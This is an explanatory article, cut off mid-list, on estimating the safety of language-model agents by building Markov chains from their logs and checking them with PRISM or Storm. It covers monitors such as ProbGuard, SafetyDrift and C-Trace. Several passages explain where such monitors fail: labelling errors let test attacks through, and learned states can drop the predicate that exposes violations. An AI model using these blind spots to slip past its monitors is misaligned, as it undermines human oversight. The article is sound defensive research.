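# Probabilistic model checking of language-model agents from their execution logs

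## Agents, logs, Markov chains and model checkers

Probabilistic model checking is a technique for computing how likely a system is to behave in a given way, for instance to finish a job or to reach a dangerous state. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, date the technique's first algorithms to about thirty years earlier and name communication protocols and distributed algorithms as natural subjects for it. The designers of such a protocol specify its probabilities themselves, often as coin flips. Since 2025, a few research groups have applied the technique to agents built from large language models. Nobody specifies the probabilities of these agents, so the researchers estimate them from records of the agents' past runs.

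In this literature, an *agent* is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task and a list of tools, then calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next call until the task ends. For example, when a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, a shop's refund agent might look up the order, ask for proof of identity, call the payment tool and send a reply. The software around the agent usually logs each step, and the log of one run is a *trace*. Wang and Wei (2025), who present a safety monitor for agents called *ProbGuard*, write a trace as v₀ –a₁→ v₁ –a₂→ v₂ and so on, where each a is an action and each v is the state of the agent and its surroundings at that moment. The same complaint can produce different traces, because the language model samples its output at random and the customer may answer differently.

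### What a pass rate leaves open

Agents are usually graded by their pass rate, the share of test runs that ended well. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) objects that evaluators often score agents by one number at the end, even though agents run as sequences of steps. For example, suppose a quick refund agent has, at every step, a 30% chance of completing the refund, a 10% chance of failing for good and a 60% chance of carrying on. For a slow agent, these chances are 7.5%, 2.5% and 90%. With no limit on steps, both agents succeed in 75% of runs, so their pass rates are equal. If every run stops after five steps, the quick agent succeeds in 69% of runs and the slow one in 31%, a difference that matters to a shop that pays for each call to the language model.

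A pass rate also estimates the chance of success only before a run starts. Someone watching a live run wants the chance that it will go wrong, given what has already happened. In Wang and Wei's example, a household robot puts water on to boil and then goes out to the porch to fetch a package, under a rule that it may not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. After nine minutes the robot has broken no rule, so a monitor that only detects broken rules reports nothing, even though the robot needs to act now to avoid breaking one.

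If the shop buys a payment service that times out half as often, the new pass rate cannot be predicted from the old one, which does not separate payment failures from all the others. With a model that has a separate probability for each step, an engineer can change the payment step alone and recompute the pass rate. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves as before everywhere else, which may be false because an agent that meets fewer timeouts may also stop double-checking its payments.

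### Markov chains and decision processes

A *Markov chain* is a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The chains in these papers are discrete-time Markov chains (DTMCs), meaning that time advances in whole steps. The quick refund agent is one. Its states are *working*, *refunded* and *failed*. From *working*, it stays there with probability 0.6, moves to *refunded* with probability 0.3 and moves to *failed* with probability 0.1.

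*Refunded* and *failed* are *absorbing states*, which the chain never leaves, and they mark the end of a run. Choosing absorbing states can involve a judgement. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses "violated" as its absorbing state, so a run that breaks a safety rule counts as a violation however well the agent behaves afterwards.

A *reachability probability* is the chance of ever entering a given set of states. Let x be the quick agent's chance of reaching *refunded* from *working*. At each step, the agent moves from *working* to *refunded* with probability 0.3 and stays in *working* with probability 0.6, in which case its chance is still x. So x = 0.3 + 0.6x, which gives x = 0.75. A chain with a thousand states gives a thousand such equations, and solving them is most of what the software does.

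All of this depends on the *Markov property*, the assumption that the current state alone determines the probabilities of what follows. The assumption fails if the refund agent gives up more readily after a third failed identity check than after a first, but the chain has only one state for "customer not verified". The chain then assigns both situations the same average probability of giving up. An analyst can include the number of failed checks in the state, but this creates more states and leaves fewer observations of each. A language-model agent chooses its next action based on the whole interaction so far, which is also part of Wang and Wei's definition, so for any short list of states the property will hold only approximately, and how closely it holds depends on the states chosen.

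A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a Markov chain with choices. Each state offers actions, and each action has its own transition probabilities. Suppose the *working* state offers "try again", with the probabilities above, and "hand over to a human", which leads to a refund 60% of the time and to failure 40% of the time. The probability of a refund then depends on the agent's choices, ranging from 60% if it always hands over to 75% if it always tries again. According to Hensel and colleagues, such open choices can represent an adversary in the environment or a part of the design that nobody has settled yet. A plain chain is enough to describe the habits that an existing agent shows in its logs. An MDP is better for working out which action would have been best, or how badly things could go.

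### Questions in PCTL, answers from PRISM and Storm

Analysts write queries about such models in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. Three queries about the quick refund agent cover most of the kinds found in this literature.

- What is the chance that the run ever ends in a refund? In symbols, `P=? [ F "refunded" ]`, where F means "at some point". The answer is 0.75.
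- What is the chance of a refund within five steps? `P=? [ F<=5 "refunded" ]`, and the answer is about 0.69.
- Is the chance of never failing at least 90%? `P>=0.9 [ G !"failed" ]`, where G means "at every step" and the exclamation mark means "not". The answer is no, since that chance is only 75%.

ProbGuard's central query replaces the 90% in the third query with a question mark, to compute the probability that the run never enters an unsafe state. The older logic CTL, which lacks the P operator, can only express whether every possible path avoids unsafe states. When a system samples its actions at random, some path nearly always reaches an unsafe state, even if that path is unlikely, so the answer is nearly always "no" and of little use.

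PCTL can also express the order of events. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety, gives the example of requiring the probability that an agent accesses data without prior authentication to be below 0.01. The refund version is `P<0.01 [ !"verified" U "paid" ]`, where U means "until" and the whole formula means that the probability of a payment being made before the customer is verified must be below 0.01.

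The programs that answer these queries are called *model checkers*. The two relevant here are PRISM and Storm. PRISM is older, and Storm, which Hensel and colleagues released as open source in 2017, also reads PRISM's modelling language. A model checker takes a model and a property. The model can be a short program in that language or, for small cases, a list of states and transitions. The checker returns yes or no if the query contains a threshold and a number if it contains a question mark, unless it runs out of memory or time. Both programs can also answer questions beyond PCTL's yes-or-no and probability queries. For example, if the analyst assigns a number to each step, Storm can compute the expected total over a run. Assigning one to every step gives the average run length, which is 2.5 steps for the quick agent and 10 for the slow agent.

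Hensel and colleagues describe a model checker's results as guaranteed correct, provided that the implementation is correct. This guarantee covers only what follows from the model, not whether the model matches the real system. If the true chance of a refund at each step is 0.2 but the model uses 0.3, PRISM will return a wrong answer, however precisely it computes it. This is a small concern for a protocol that flips a fair coin, but it is the main problem for an agent, because someone has to reconstruct both the states and the probabilities.

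### Predicate abstraction, from code and from traces

The three states of the refund chain were a simplification. A real trace contains order numbers, amounts, tool outputs and whatever the customer typed, so hardly any situation occurs twice, and we have to group situations before we can count repeats. *Predicate abstraction* groups them using predicates, which are statements that are true or false at each step. With the predicates "the customer is verified" and "the payment has gone out", each situation is reduced to one of four pairs of truth values, called its *abstract state*. In general, n predicates φ₁, …, φₙ map a situation v to the row (φ₁(v), …, φₙ(v)). There are at most 2ⁿ such rows, or 1,024 for ten predicates.

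Predicate abstraction comes from program verification, where Graf and Saïdi introduced it in 1997. There, it starts from an exact description of everything the system can do, such as a program's code. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) describes the probabilistic version. The abstraction includes a transition out of an abstract state if at least one concrete state it represents can make the corresponding move, and a constraint solver checks each candidate transition. The abstraction therefore covers every behaviour of the real system and may include some that the system does not have. If the worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state is below some bound in the abstraction, it is also below that bound in the system. The drawback is false alarms, which arise when the abstraction contains paths to unsafe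 states that no real run could follow. The usual remedy is to add predicates until those paths disappear.

Predicate abstraction applied to traces still lumps states together, but it no longer guarantees that a missing transition is impossible. If the refund agent were an ordinary program with a line that allows payment only after verification, an abstraction of its code would have no transition from "not verified, not paid" to "not verified, paid", which would prove that the program can't make that transition. In a chain built from 200 traces, the same gap only means that the transition didn't occur in those 200 runs. If the agent actually pays an unverified customer once in every hundred runs, there is about a 13% chance that 200 independent runs contain no example.

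A chain built from traces can also err in the other direction, by allowing runs that the agent would never produce. Two runs may pass through the same abstract state, one after a single polite message and the other after a twelve-message quarrel. The chain then allows the start of one run to be followed by the end of the other, a combination that no log contains. If the Markov property holds, such combinations are legitimate, and they make it possible to estimate the behaviour of unseen runs from a few hundred traces. If it doesn't hold, the agent may never produce them. An answer from a trace-built chain is therefore an estimate that can be too high or too low.

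A refund agent has to be analysed from its traces because code describes only part of the system. The loop around the language model has code, but a very large neural network makes the decisions, and the customer has no code at all. Vinzent and colleagues verify neural networks in a much smaller setting. Their feed-forward networks choose from a fixed list of actions, in systems whose variables are bounded integers and whose rules are all written out. Even there, when they encoded the problems directly for existing probabilistic model checkers, the checkers solved almost none of them.

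### From log to answer in five steps

The published analyses differ a great deal in detail, but the work falls into the same order.

1. **Choose the states.** The analyst writes predicates by hand, or has a procedure derive the states from the traces, and adds absorbing states for the ways in which a run can end.
2. **Count.** If the logs contain 500 steps that start in *working*, and 300 of them stay there while 150 lead to *refunded* and 50 to *failed*, the estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Many allowed transitions will never have occurred. *Smoothing* adds a small count to each of them so that "not yet seen" does not turn into "impossible".
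3. **Query.** The chain and a PCTL formula go into PRISM or Storm.
4. **Test the fit.** The quick agent's chain implies that 60% of runs last longer than one step and 36% longer than two. If fresh logs show something else, the chain is wrong. Nothing in the first three steps would have revealed it, since a model checker computes just as happily on a bad chain as on a good one.
5. **Use the result.** An engineer can compare two versions of an agent, or run the chain beside a live agent as a monitor. ProbGuard intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe drops below a *safety threshold*, so a higher threshold makes a stricter monitor.

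### The published work so far

Six works from thirteen months make up the core of the field.

- August 2025: ProbGuard, which Wang and Wei first posted under the title *Pro2Guard*, learns a Markov chain from traces and warns of likely violations.
- September 2025: Roham Koohestani's AgentGuard learns an MDP while the agent is running.
- January 2026: Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, build the states from execution logs instead of by hand.
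- March 2026: *SafetyDrift* follows agents through levels of risk up to a violation.
- April 2026: *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, which fits an absorbing chain to traces and tests how well it fits.
- August 2026: *Automata from Agent Traces* appears, as does a neighbouring work, *ATLAS* (2026), in which a language model guides the abstraction for a learned probabilistic state machine.

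This literature is small. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents. Thirteen use temporal logic without probabilities, in which a rule either holds or fails. Only one, ProbGuard, uses Markov chains or MDPs, which is why the survey lists probabilistic specification among its ten open problems. ProbGuard itself is only partly about language models, because the driving system in one of its two test domains consists of other neural networks and hand-written control logic.

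The count of one is somewhat too low. A fairer description would be a handful of papers, most of them less than a year old. The survey's main search closed on 29 May 2026, and a repeat search in September found eleven relevant records outside the corpus. The first search had missed ten of these, including AgentGuard, and the eleventh appeared only in late June. TriCEGAR, SafetyDrift and TraceToChain had all appeared by the end of May, but they are neither in the corpus nor among the eleven.

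Wang and Wei report that ProbGuard does its model checking with PRISM, and they give the PCTL query that it runs. Because they built ProbGuard, they are the more reliable source on which software it uses. Yet Dantas and colleagues state in their survey that no study in their corpus applies PRISM-style PCTL checking to the plans of language-model agents, and they recommend doing so as a natural extension of ProbGuard. They also write in the survey's appendix that ProbGuard relies on PCTL. Perhaps they meant "plans" narrowly, as action sequences that an agent commits to in advance, though they do not make that distinction elsewhere.

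## Writing the predicates by hand

A line in the refund agent's log might show that the identity tool ran at 14:02 for a certain order and returned "match". To place this line in a Markov chain, an analyst needs a rule that turns it and the lines before it into truth values for a few predicates. Dantas and colleagues give "authenticated", "budget_exceeded" and "pii_exposed" (PII is personally identifiable information) as examples for agents. The first two are much easier to evaluate than the third. A script can copy "authenticated" from the identity tool's result and work out "budget_exceeded" by adding up costs, but a person or a program has to read and judge text to evaluate "pii_exposed".

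The analyst also has to decide which log lines count as evidence. The agent's statement "the customer is verified" is only a claim, so the predicate should become true only when the identity tool returns a match. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), which describes a common event format for records from models, tools and workflows, similarly doesn't count a model's statement that someone approved an action as evidence of approval.

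*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies this strictly. Its monitor, C-Trace, checks agents against parts of the EU's data protection law, and the running example is a shop agent with a refund tool. C-Trace turns each run into six kinds of event: user message, assistant message, tool call, tool result, consent and erasure request. When a customer writes that they agreed to marketing emails yesterday, C-Trace records a user message but no consent event, because only the shop's own opt-in mechanism can create one. It does record an erasure request when a message clearly asks for erasure, presumably because asking is all the customer has to do.

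### ProbGuard's rows and its table of allowed transitions

ProbGuard's method for building states comes from *Pro2Guard* (Wang et al., 2025), which represents each abstract state as a row of ones and zeros, with one digit per predicate. The robot that must not leave the stove unattended has three predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and it has been away for longer than a limit T. While the robot stands beside the boiling water, its row is (1, 1, 0). When it goes out to the porch, the row becomes (1, 0, 0), and if it stays there too long, the row becomes (1, 0, 1), which is the unsafe state.

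Three predicates give eight rows, but some are impossible. If the timer resets whenever the robot comes back, a robot in the kitchen cannot have been away for longer than T. This rules out (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) and leaves six states. ProbGuard checks for impossible rows with a function that returns true or false for each one.

A second function does the same for pairs of rows, and its results form a table of allowed transitions. In the driving domain, the table rules out any move from "collision" to "no collision", since a collision cannot be undone. Other entries might follow from an object's type or from two attributes that exclude each other. The table matters most for smoothing, which ProbGuard applies only to the allowed transitions. Without the table, smoothing would give impossible transitions a nonzero probability.

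Wang and Sun take their predicates from the safety rule. A rule against running a microwave with a fork inside yields two predicates, "the fork is in the microwave" and "the microwave is on". Their four combinations, plus a state for the end of the task, make a chain of five states. One traffic rule requires a car to slow to below 0.5 km/h within two time frames when the light is yellow and a stop line is ahead. It yields predicates for the light, the stop line and the speed, but these three can't show whether the car met the deadline, because that depends on more than one moment. Wang and Sun therefore add a predicate for whether the car broke the law in the past 100 time frames. In the stove example, "time away above T" similarly includes part of the past in the present state.

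To use ProbGuard in a new domain, a developer writes five functions, which translate an observation into a row, translate a row back, list the possible rows, give the allowed transitions and pick out the unsafe rows. The abstractions took roughly 200 to 250 lines of Python each for household robots and driving, the two domains that Wang and Sun tested. That is a modest amount, but it doesn't include the time spent choosing the predicates.

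### SafetyDrift's scales and risk levels

*SafetyDrift* uses three ordered scales instead of yes-or-no predicates, and the same scales serve for every task.

- **Data exposure** is the most sensitive kind of data that the agent has accessed so far: none, public, internal, sensitive or credentials.
- **Tool escalation** is the most powerful kind of tool that it has used so far: read-only, file writing, code execution or network access.
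- **Reversibility** is whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all.

These scales have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. The program assigns each combination to one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated) by trying twelve rules in order until one applies. A small table can show the rules' combined effect.

| Data exposure | Read-only | File writing | Code execution | Network access |
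|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or public | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Internal | safe | mild | mild | mild |
| Sensitive | mild | mild; elevated if irreversible | elevated | critical; violated if irreversible |
| Credentials | elevated | elevated | critical | critical; violated if irreversible |

An agent that reads a password file is therefore at "elevated", because it has not sent the passwords anywhere. If it then sends an email, it is at "violated", because sending an email cannot be undone.

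The first two scales can only go up. After each action, the program keeps the larger of the action's data exposure and the highest value so far, and it does the same for tools. Suppose an agent reads credentials at its second step and spends the next six steps tidying a document. A state that described only the latest action would look harmless at step eight. SafetyDrift's state still includes "credentials", so the chain can assign a higher risk to an email at step nine. SafetyDrift argues that the Markov property holds approximately for its states because they include some of what matters about the past.

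However, a running maximum does not keep the order of events. An agent that emails a public newsletter and then reads a password file has the maxima "credentials" and "network access", the same as if it had read the passwords first, and the rules put it at "critical". If it next permanently deletes a temporary file, and the labelling counts this as irreversible, the state becomes "violated", even though the agent has sent nothing since it read the passwords.

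Reversibility follows a different rule: the update formula takes the value of the latest action. Under the table alone, an agent that had leaked data could return to "critical" with its next harmless step. SafetyDrift prevents this by declaring "violated" absorbing.

The labels are also coarse. Fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity label 85% of steps, and the language model Claude Haiku labels the remaining 15%. Neither method checks what an action contains. An agent that removes all personal details from a summary before emailing it gets the same label as one that pastes in the raw customer records. The paper acknowledges that some of its recorded violations may therefore not be real.

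### Five states for the refund agent

The refund agent is an invented example. It must not issue a refund before the customer is verified. Five states describe its runs.

- **U**: the customer is not verified.
- **V**: the customer is verified, and the last tool call worked.
- **E**: the last tool call failed, whether or not the customer is verified.
- **Done**: the agent issued a refund after verification.
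- **Failed**: the agent issued a refund without verification, or the run ended without a refund.

E takes priority over U, so a run with an unverified customer is in E if an order lookup has just timed out. A tool call "fails" if it times out or returns an error. An identity check that runs properly and rejects the customer does not count as a failure, so the state remains U. *Done* and *Failed* are absorbing. A step is one tool call, or the end of the run if the run ends without a refund.

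Here is one log of eight lines with the state after each line.

| Line | What the log records | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer reports a broken kettle and asks for a refund | U (start) |
| 2 | The order lookup returns the order | U |
| 3 | The identity check times out | E |
| 4 | The identity check returns a match | V |
| 5 | The agent asks which card the refund should go to | V (no new step) |
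| 6 | The payment call returns an error | E |
| 7 | The payment call succeeds | Done |
| 8 | The agent sends a confirmation | Done (run over) |

Lines 1, 5 and 8 contain no tool call, so the run reduces to the sequence U, U, E, V, E, *Done*. This adds five transitions to the chain: U to U, U to E, E to V, V to E and E to *Done*.

The refund agent also needs a table of allowed transitions. Two of the fifteen conceivable moves out of U, V and E are forbidden. U cannot lead directly to *Done*, because a refund to an unverified customer counts as *Failed*. V cannot lead to U, because a customer stays verified for the rest of the run.

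Five states are few enough to check every calculation by hand, but E combines verified and unverified customers. The chain therefore allows the path U, E, *Done*, which joins one customer's failed order lookup to another customer's successful payment retry. It also allows V, E, U, in which a customer loses their verification after an error. The table can't exclude either path, because each move is legitimate for some customer. Splitting E into "failed, verified" and "failed, not verified" would remove both.

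*Failed* has a similar problem, since it covers both a payment to a possible fraudster and a customer who gave up. A shop that wants the probability of an unauthorised payment has to split that state too.

### Too few predicates, and too many

Predicates taken only from the safety rule tend to leave out how far the task has progressed. If T in the stove example is the ten minutes that the rule allows, the robot's row is (1, 0, 0) both one minute and nine minutes after it leaves. The chain assigns both moments the same risk, although the second is far more urgent. An extra predicate such as "away for more than eight minutes" would separate them. Similarly, a refund chain with only "verified" and "paid" could estimate how often the agent breaks its rule, but could not distinguish an agent about to pay from one stuck in a loop of failing calls.

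A typical symptom is a risk estimate that seems the wrong way round. In the chain for one of Wang and Sun's driving scenarios, a left turn at a junction, a car with nothing ahead of it has a 47% chance of eventually colliding if it is almost stationary and 42% if it is moving faster. Wang and Sun suggest that objects hidden from view may explain the high risk for the slow car. The missing information may also be the car's position, since an almost stationary car may still have the whole junction to cross, while a faster one may already be through. To test this, one could group the visits to each state by position and compare what happened next. If the groups differ clearly, the state should include position.

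Choosing states by how easily their successors can be predicted can mislead. When SafetyDrift removed data exposure from its states, the accuracy of next-state predictions rose from 74.0% to 80.9%. SafetyDrift attributes this to the overlap between data exposure and tool escalation, since agents that read sensitive data usually moved on to stronger tools in the same or the next step. It kept the data exposure scale anyway, because without it running code on public data would look the same as running code on credentials. I think this was the right choice, because merging states often makes prediction easier, and a chain with a single state would be useless despite its 100% accuracy.

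The opposite mistake is to add a predicate for everything that might matter. Each new predicate doubles the number of possible rows, but the logs stay the same size. Suppose a shop has 200 refund runs of about six steps each, or 1,200 steps in all. Three predicates give 8 possible rows, with an average of 150 steps per row. Ten predicates give 1,024 rows, with an average of about one step per row, and most rows would be empty because runs cluster in a few common situations. SafetyDrift had 2,375 transitions, which is about 40 for each of its 60 combinations but 475 for each of its five risk levels, and it fitted its chain to the risk levels.

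When a live agent enters a state whose row is empty, ProbGuard's smoothing gives every allowed successor the same probability, so the resulting risk reflects the analyst's table and nothing that the agent has done. The analyst can find such rows by counting the visits to each state. They should probably merge any state that has only a few visits with a neighbour, unless it is one of the unsafe states under analysis.

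### Predicates judged by a language model

Some predicates, such as "the customer is angry" or "the message contains personal data", can't be determined from a tool result. A common solution is to have another language model judge each step, but this adds that model's mistakes to the data.

Suppose a judge also decides "verified" for the refund agent and is wrong on 5% of steps, independently each time. In a run with ten steps in V, it has a 40% chance of misreading at least one of them as U. A single misreading in the middle of the run creates two false transitions, V to U and then U to V. The table forbids the first, so the counting procedure in *Pro2Guard* skips it. But the second is allowed, so it is counted and makes verification look easier than it is. It would also be better to count the skipped transitions rather than drop them silently, because each one is evidence of a labelling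 error or a mistake in the table.

Kahani and colleagues tested how errors of this kind affect C-Trace. When its extractor recognised every category of personal data correctly, none of the test attacks got past the monitor. After they made the extractor miss some categories and invent others, at a rate of 10% per category, up to 12% of attacks succeeded and the monitor raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless cases.

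Rounding a judge's probability to one or zero loses information, even when the judge is well calibrated. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two messages that may mention a confidential client. A classifier puts the probability at 0.45 for the first and 0.25 for the second. With a cut-off of 0.5, both predicates are false, so the agent is allowed to send the contents to an outside service. But the chance that at least one message mentions the client is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. The paper's monitor keeps the probabilities and computes an upper bound on the risk that holds however the errors are correlated. A chain built on rows of ones and zeros can't do this without a larger change to the method.

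An analyst can measure the judge's error rate with little effort. Solko-Breslin and colleagues recommend running such a tool on labelled examples, counting its errors and computing a Clopper-Pearson bound, which is an upper limit on the true error rate at a chosen confidence. If a judge makes 5 errors in 200 examples, its observed error rate is 2.5% and the 95% upper bound is about 5.2%. The bound is only useful if the examples resemble the agent's real logs, and it assumes that the trials are independent.

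### What counts as a step

The chain's probabilities are all per step, so they depend on what counts as a step. In the log above, each tool call is a step, and the run's only step from V leads to E. If every line were a step, line 5 would add a transition from V to V, and the share of steps from V that lead to an error would fall from 1 to 1/2, although the agent did the same things.

A step in ProbGuard's household domain is one action by the agent, while a step in its driving domain is a control cycle of 100 milliseconds. "Within five steps" therefore means within five actions for the robot and within half a second for the car. Shorter steps also push the probability of staying in the same state towards one. If a car has a 10% chance of leaving a state in any given second, it has only about a 1% chance of leaving in one cycle.

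The probability of *ever* reaching a state does not change if the shorter steps only add waiting. The quick and the slow refund agent are equally likely to succeed in the end, but the slow one takes four times as many steps on average. The two could be the same agent, with one log that counts tool calls and another that counts four smaller events for each call. The slow agent's lower success rate after five steps would then be due only to how its log counts steps. A step-limited query therefore gives a fair comparison of two agents only if both logs use the same unit.

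For a refund agent, a tool call is a sensible unit because money moves and errors occur during tool calls. Messages would suit a shop concerned about long, irritating conversations. Clock ticks are useful when the deadline is in minutes, but they are a poor fit for tools that take a fairly constant time. If a payment always takes between 20 and 30 seconds, a chain with one waiting state and one-second ticks gives it the same chance of finishing in the first second as in the twenty-fifth, provided it is still running by then.

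## Letting the traces define the states

Whenever a shop changes its refund agent's tools, someone has to review the hand-written predicates. Koohestani and colleagues cite this upkeep as one reason to derive the states from the logs instead. The published analyses do this by giving each kind of action its own state, clustering similar steps, or learning a decision tree over the logged variables.

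### One state per activity

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) define the state by what happened last. They give each message in a log a short label, called an *activity*, such as the name of the tool that the agent called, and then build an automaton, which is a set of states with the permitted moves between them.

1. Insert every run into a prefix tree, in which each distinct beginning of a run has its own node.
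2. Merge all nodes that end in the same activity. This leaves one state per activity, plus a start state.
3. Delete every transition that occurred only once in the logs, unless it is the only way out of its state.

Suppose the refund agent's logs contain 200 runs. In 100 of them, the agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity and pays. In the other 100, the identity check times out, so the agent repeats it before paying. The prefix tree has six nodes: the start, "lookup", "lookup, check", "lookup, check, pay", "lookup, check, check" and "lookup, check, check, pay". Merging leaves four states: start, lookup, check and pay. The two nodes that end in "check" are now one state with a loop, so the automaton also accepts runs with three or more checks, which never occur in the logs.

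Of the 300 checks in these logs, 100 led to another check and 200 to a payment. The merged chain therefore gives a two-in-three chance of a payment after any check, even one that timed out, although the real agent never paid after a timeout. Using separate activities for "check: match" and "check: timeout" would solve this, but it amounts to writing a predicate by hand. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the way they extract activities is specific to each dataset and needs domain knowledge.

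Deleting rare transitions is a poor choice for safety work. If the agent once skipped the identity check and paid straight after the lookup, step 3 would remove that transition, which may be the one the shop wants to measure. The automaton also has no states for success and failure, so an analyst has to add them before asking how likely a refund is.

Cho and colleagues applied the method to twelve public datasets, including runs of coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents, and got automata with between 7 and 43 states. They built each automaton from 80% of the traces and replayed the rest. *Replay fitness* is the share of a trace's steps for which the automaton has a transition, and it averaged at least 0.997 on every dataset. High fitness is easy to reach, because replay only requires that each pair of neighbouring activities occurred somewhere in the training logs. One of the older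 algorithms in their comparison produced a single state that allows every activity, which gives a fitness of 1.

They therefore also replayed shuffled traces. The automata rejected at least 99.9% of these on the datasets tested, so they do constrain the order of activities. But a single unseen pair is enough for a rejection, which makes long shuffled traces easy to reject. Runs in the coding dataset SWE-agent average 87 steps. If each neighbouring pair in a shuffled run of that length had an independent 10% chance of being new, about 99.99% of such runs would still be rejected. Smaller changes are harder to detect. When two neighbouring activities were swapped, the automata rejected at least 93% of traces, but when one activity was deleted, as would happen if an agent skipped an identity check, they rejected only 61% for a telecom support agent.

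Perfect replay is also a poor predictor of success, because each automaton is built from successful and failed runs together and so includes behavior from both. When Cho and colleagues ranked runs by fitness alone, the ranking separated failures from successes no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50, where 1 would be perfect). For tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, they also built separate automata from the successes and the failures. The two had the same states and transitions and differed only in how often the agents used them. Replay ignores these frequencies, but a Markov chain's probabilities are calculated from them.

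The tau2-bench traces come from four language models working on the same tasks. A joint automaton replayed every model's traces with a fitness of 1.000, which Cho and colleagues take as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the structure of behaviour more than the model does. Much of this result follows from how the automaton was built, since it contains nearly every pair of activities that any of the four models produced. Automata built from one model's traces provide stronger evidence, because they replayed the other models' traces with an average fitness of 0.962 to 0.990. A team that switches models could probably keep most of its states, but it would have to estimate the probabilities again.

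Alergia, an algorithm from 1994, merges nodes only if the continuations recorded after them are statistically compatible. On the web-browsing dataset WebArena, it produced 149 states, compared with 25 for last-activity merging. Cho and colleagues prefer the smaller automaton, but some of Alergia's extra states may be useful in a Markov chain because they separate situations with different futures. However, having more states leaves fewer observations for each, and the compact states predicted failures better on most datasets.

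### Clustering similar steps

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program that turns each step into a list of numbers called a *feature vector*. Rules can extract features such as the type of tool, whether the call is a retry and which error code it returned. A pretrained encoder can also convert the agent's written reasoning into numbers. With the yes-or-no features "payment call", "error" and "verified", a successful payment to a verified customer becomes (1, 0, 1).

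The program groups these vectors by *Ward linkage*. Each step starts as its own cluster, and the program repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the sum of squared distances between steps and their cluster centres. Merging clusters of m and n steps whose centres are a distance d apart adds mn/(m + n) × d² to this sum.

TraceToChain chooses the number of clusters using the *silhouette score*. Let p be a step's average distance to the other steps in its cluster, and q its average distance to the steps in the nearest other cluster. The step's score is (q − p) divided by the larger of p and q. A step with p = 0.2 and q = 1 scores 0.8, which means it fits its cluster well. The program averages the scores for each permitted number of clusters and keeps the number with the highest average. Each cluster becomes a state, and the absorbing states for success and failure come from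 the recorded outcomes of the runs.

Under Ward's formula, merging a small cluster into a larger one adds little to the total. Joining two clusters of 100 steps whose centres are 1 apart adds 50, whereas joining a cluster of 100 with a single step at the same distance adds only 0.99. A lone payment to an unverified customer, (1, 0, 0), may therefore end up in the same cluster as a hundred authorised payments. Keeping it separate might still improve the silhouette score, but one step hardly affects an average over thousands.

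TraceToChain names its clusters after their dominant features, for example "plan", "retry" or "tool_call". In the published table, every cluster contains only one kind of step, but the traces were synthetic. In the main test of the pipeline, each step's vector had a 1 in the position of one true state and 0 elsewhere, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. The centres of any two true states were about 1.41 apart, nearly 18 times that standard deviation, so the clusters were easy to separate. TraceToChain found five or six states for each of seven simulated agent frameworks. Before it could be applied to real benchmark runs, someone would have to define stable features for their steps, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves to future work.

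A different sample of traces can also produce different clusters. To estimate the uncertainty of its probabilities, TraceToChain resamples the traces many times and refits the chain. It normally keeps the original cluster centres and assigns each resampled step to the nearest one, which leaves out uncertainty about the states themselves. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports that clustering each sample afresh gives "comparable but wider" intervals. The paper accepts that there is no uniquely correct way to map traces to states and recommends reporting the features and the number of states with every estimate.

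### Learning a tree of predicates

TriCEGAR, the system of Koohestani and colleagues, uses true-or-false predicates but selects them automatically. At each tool call, it records the tool's name, arguments and result, along with variables such as a step counter or a "tests passed" flag. The developer still chooses which variables to record. Candidate predicates can be thresholds on numbers, yes-or-no flags, or conditions on the size of a collection. The prototype doesn't yet support predicates about the content of text, so what a customer writes can affect the state only if another program first turns it into a number or a flag.

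A decision tree chooses among the candidate predicates by how much each one helps to predict the next tool call. Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how unpredictable that call is, where p runs over the shares of the different next calls. Suppose that in 100 snapshots of the refund agent, the next call is an identity check in 50, a payment in 45 and an order lookup in 5. The entropy is 1.23 bits. Splitting on "verified" gives 50 unverified snapshots, all followed by an identity check, and 50 verified ones, followed by 45 payments and 5 lookups. The entropies of the two halves are 0 and 0.47 bits, with an average of 0.23, so the split gains 1 bit. A predicate such as "the refund is above €50" gains nothing if both sides have the same mix of next calls.

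TriCEGAR splits on the predicate with the highest gain, repeats the procedure on each side and stops when no gain exceeds a set minimum. Each leaf of the finished tree is an abstract state, and the predicates on the path to the leaf define that state exactly. One leaf might be "verified, with more than two failed calls".

This criterion has a serious weakness for safety analysis, because the less an agent follows a rule, the less likely the tree is to contain the predicate needed to measure violations. If a faulty agent pays customers whether or not they are verified, for example, "verified" doesn't help predict the next call, so the tree will probably omit it. Choosing predicates that predict whether the run eventually violates the property would help, and Koohestani and colleagues mention this alternative. Their prototype uses the next tool call because the log always contains it and nobody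 has to label outcomes.

### Refining the tree with counterexamples

TriCEGAR adapts *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR), which Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000 for systems without probabilities. CEGAR starts with a coarse abstraction and splits states only where the coarseness causes a false alarm.

1. Assign every snapshot to a leaf of the tree, and estimate an MDP over the leaves from the counts.
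2. Store each run's sequence of leaves and tool calls in a prefix tree.
3. Check the property on the MDP, and stop if it holds.
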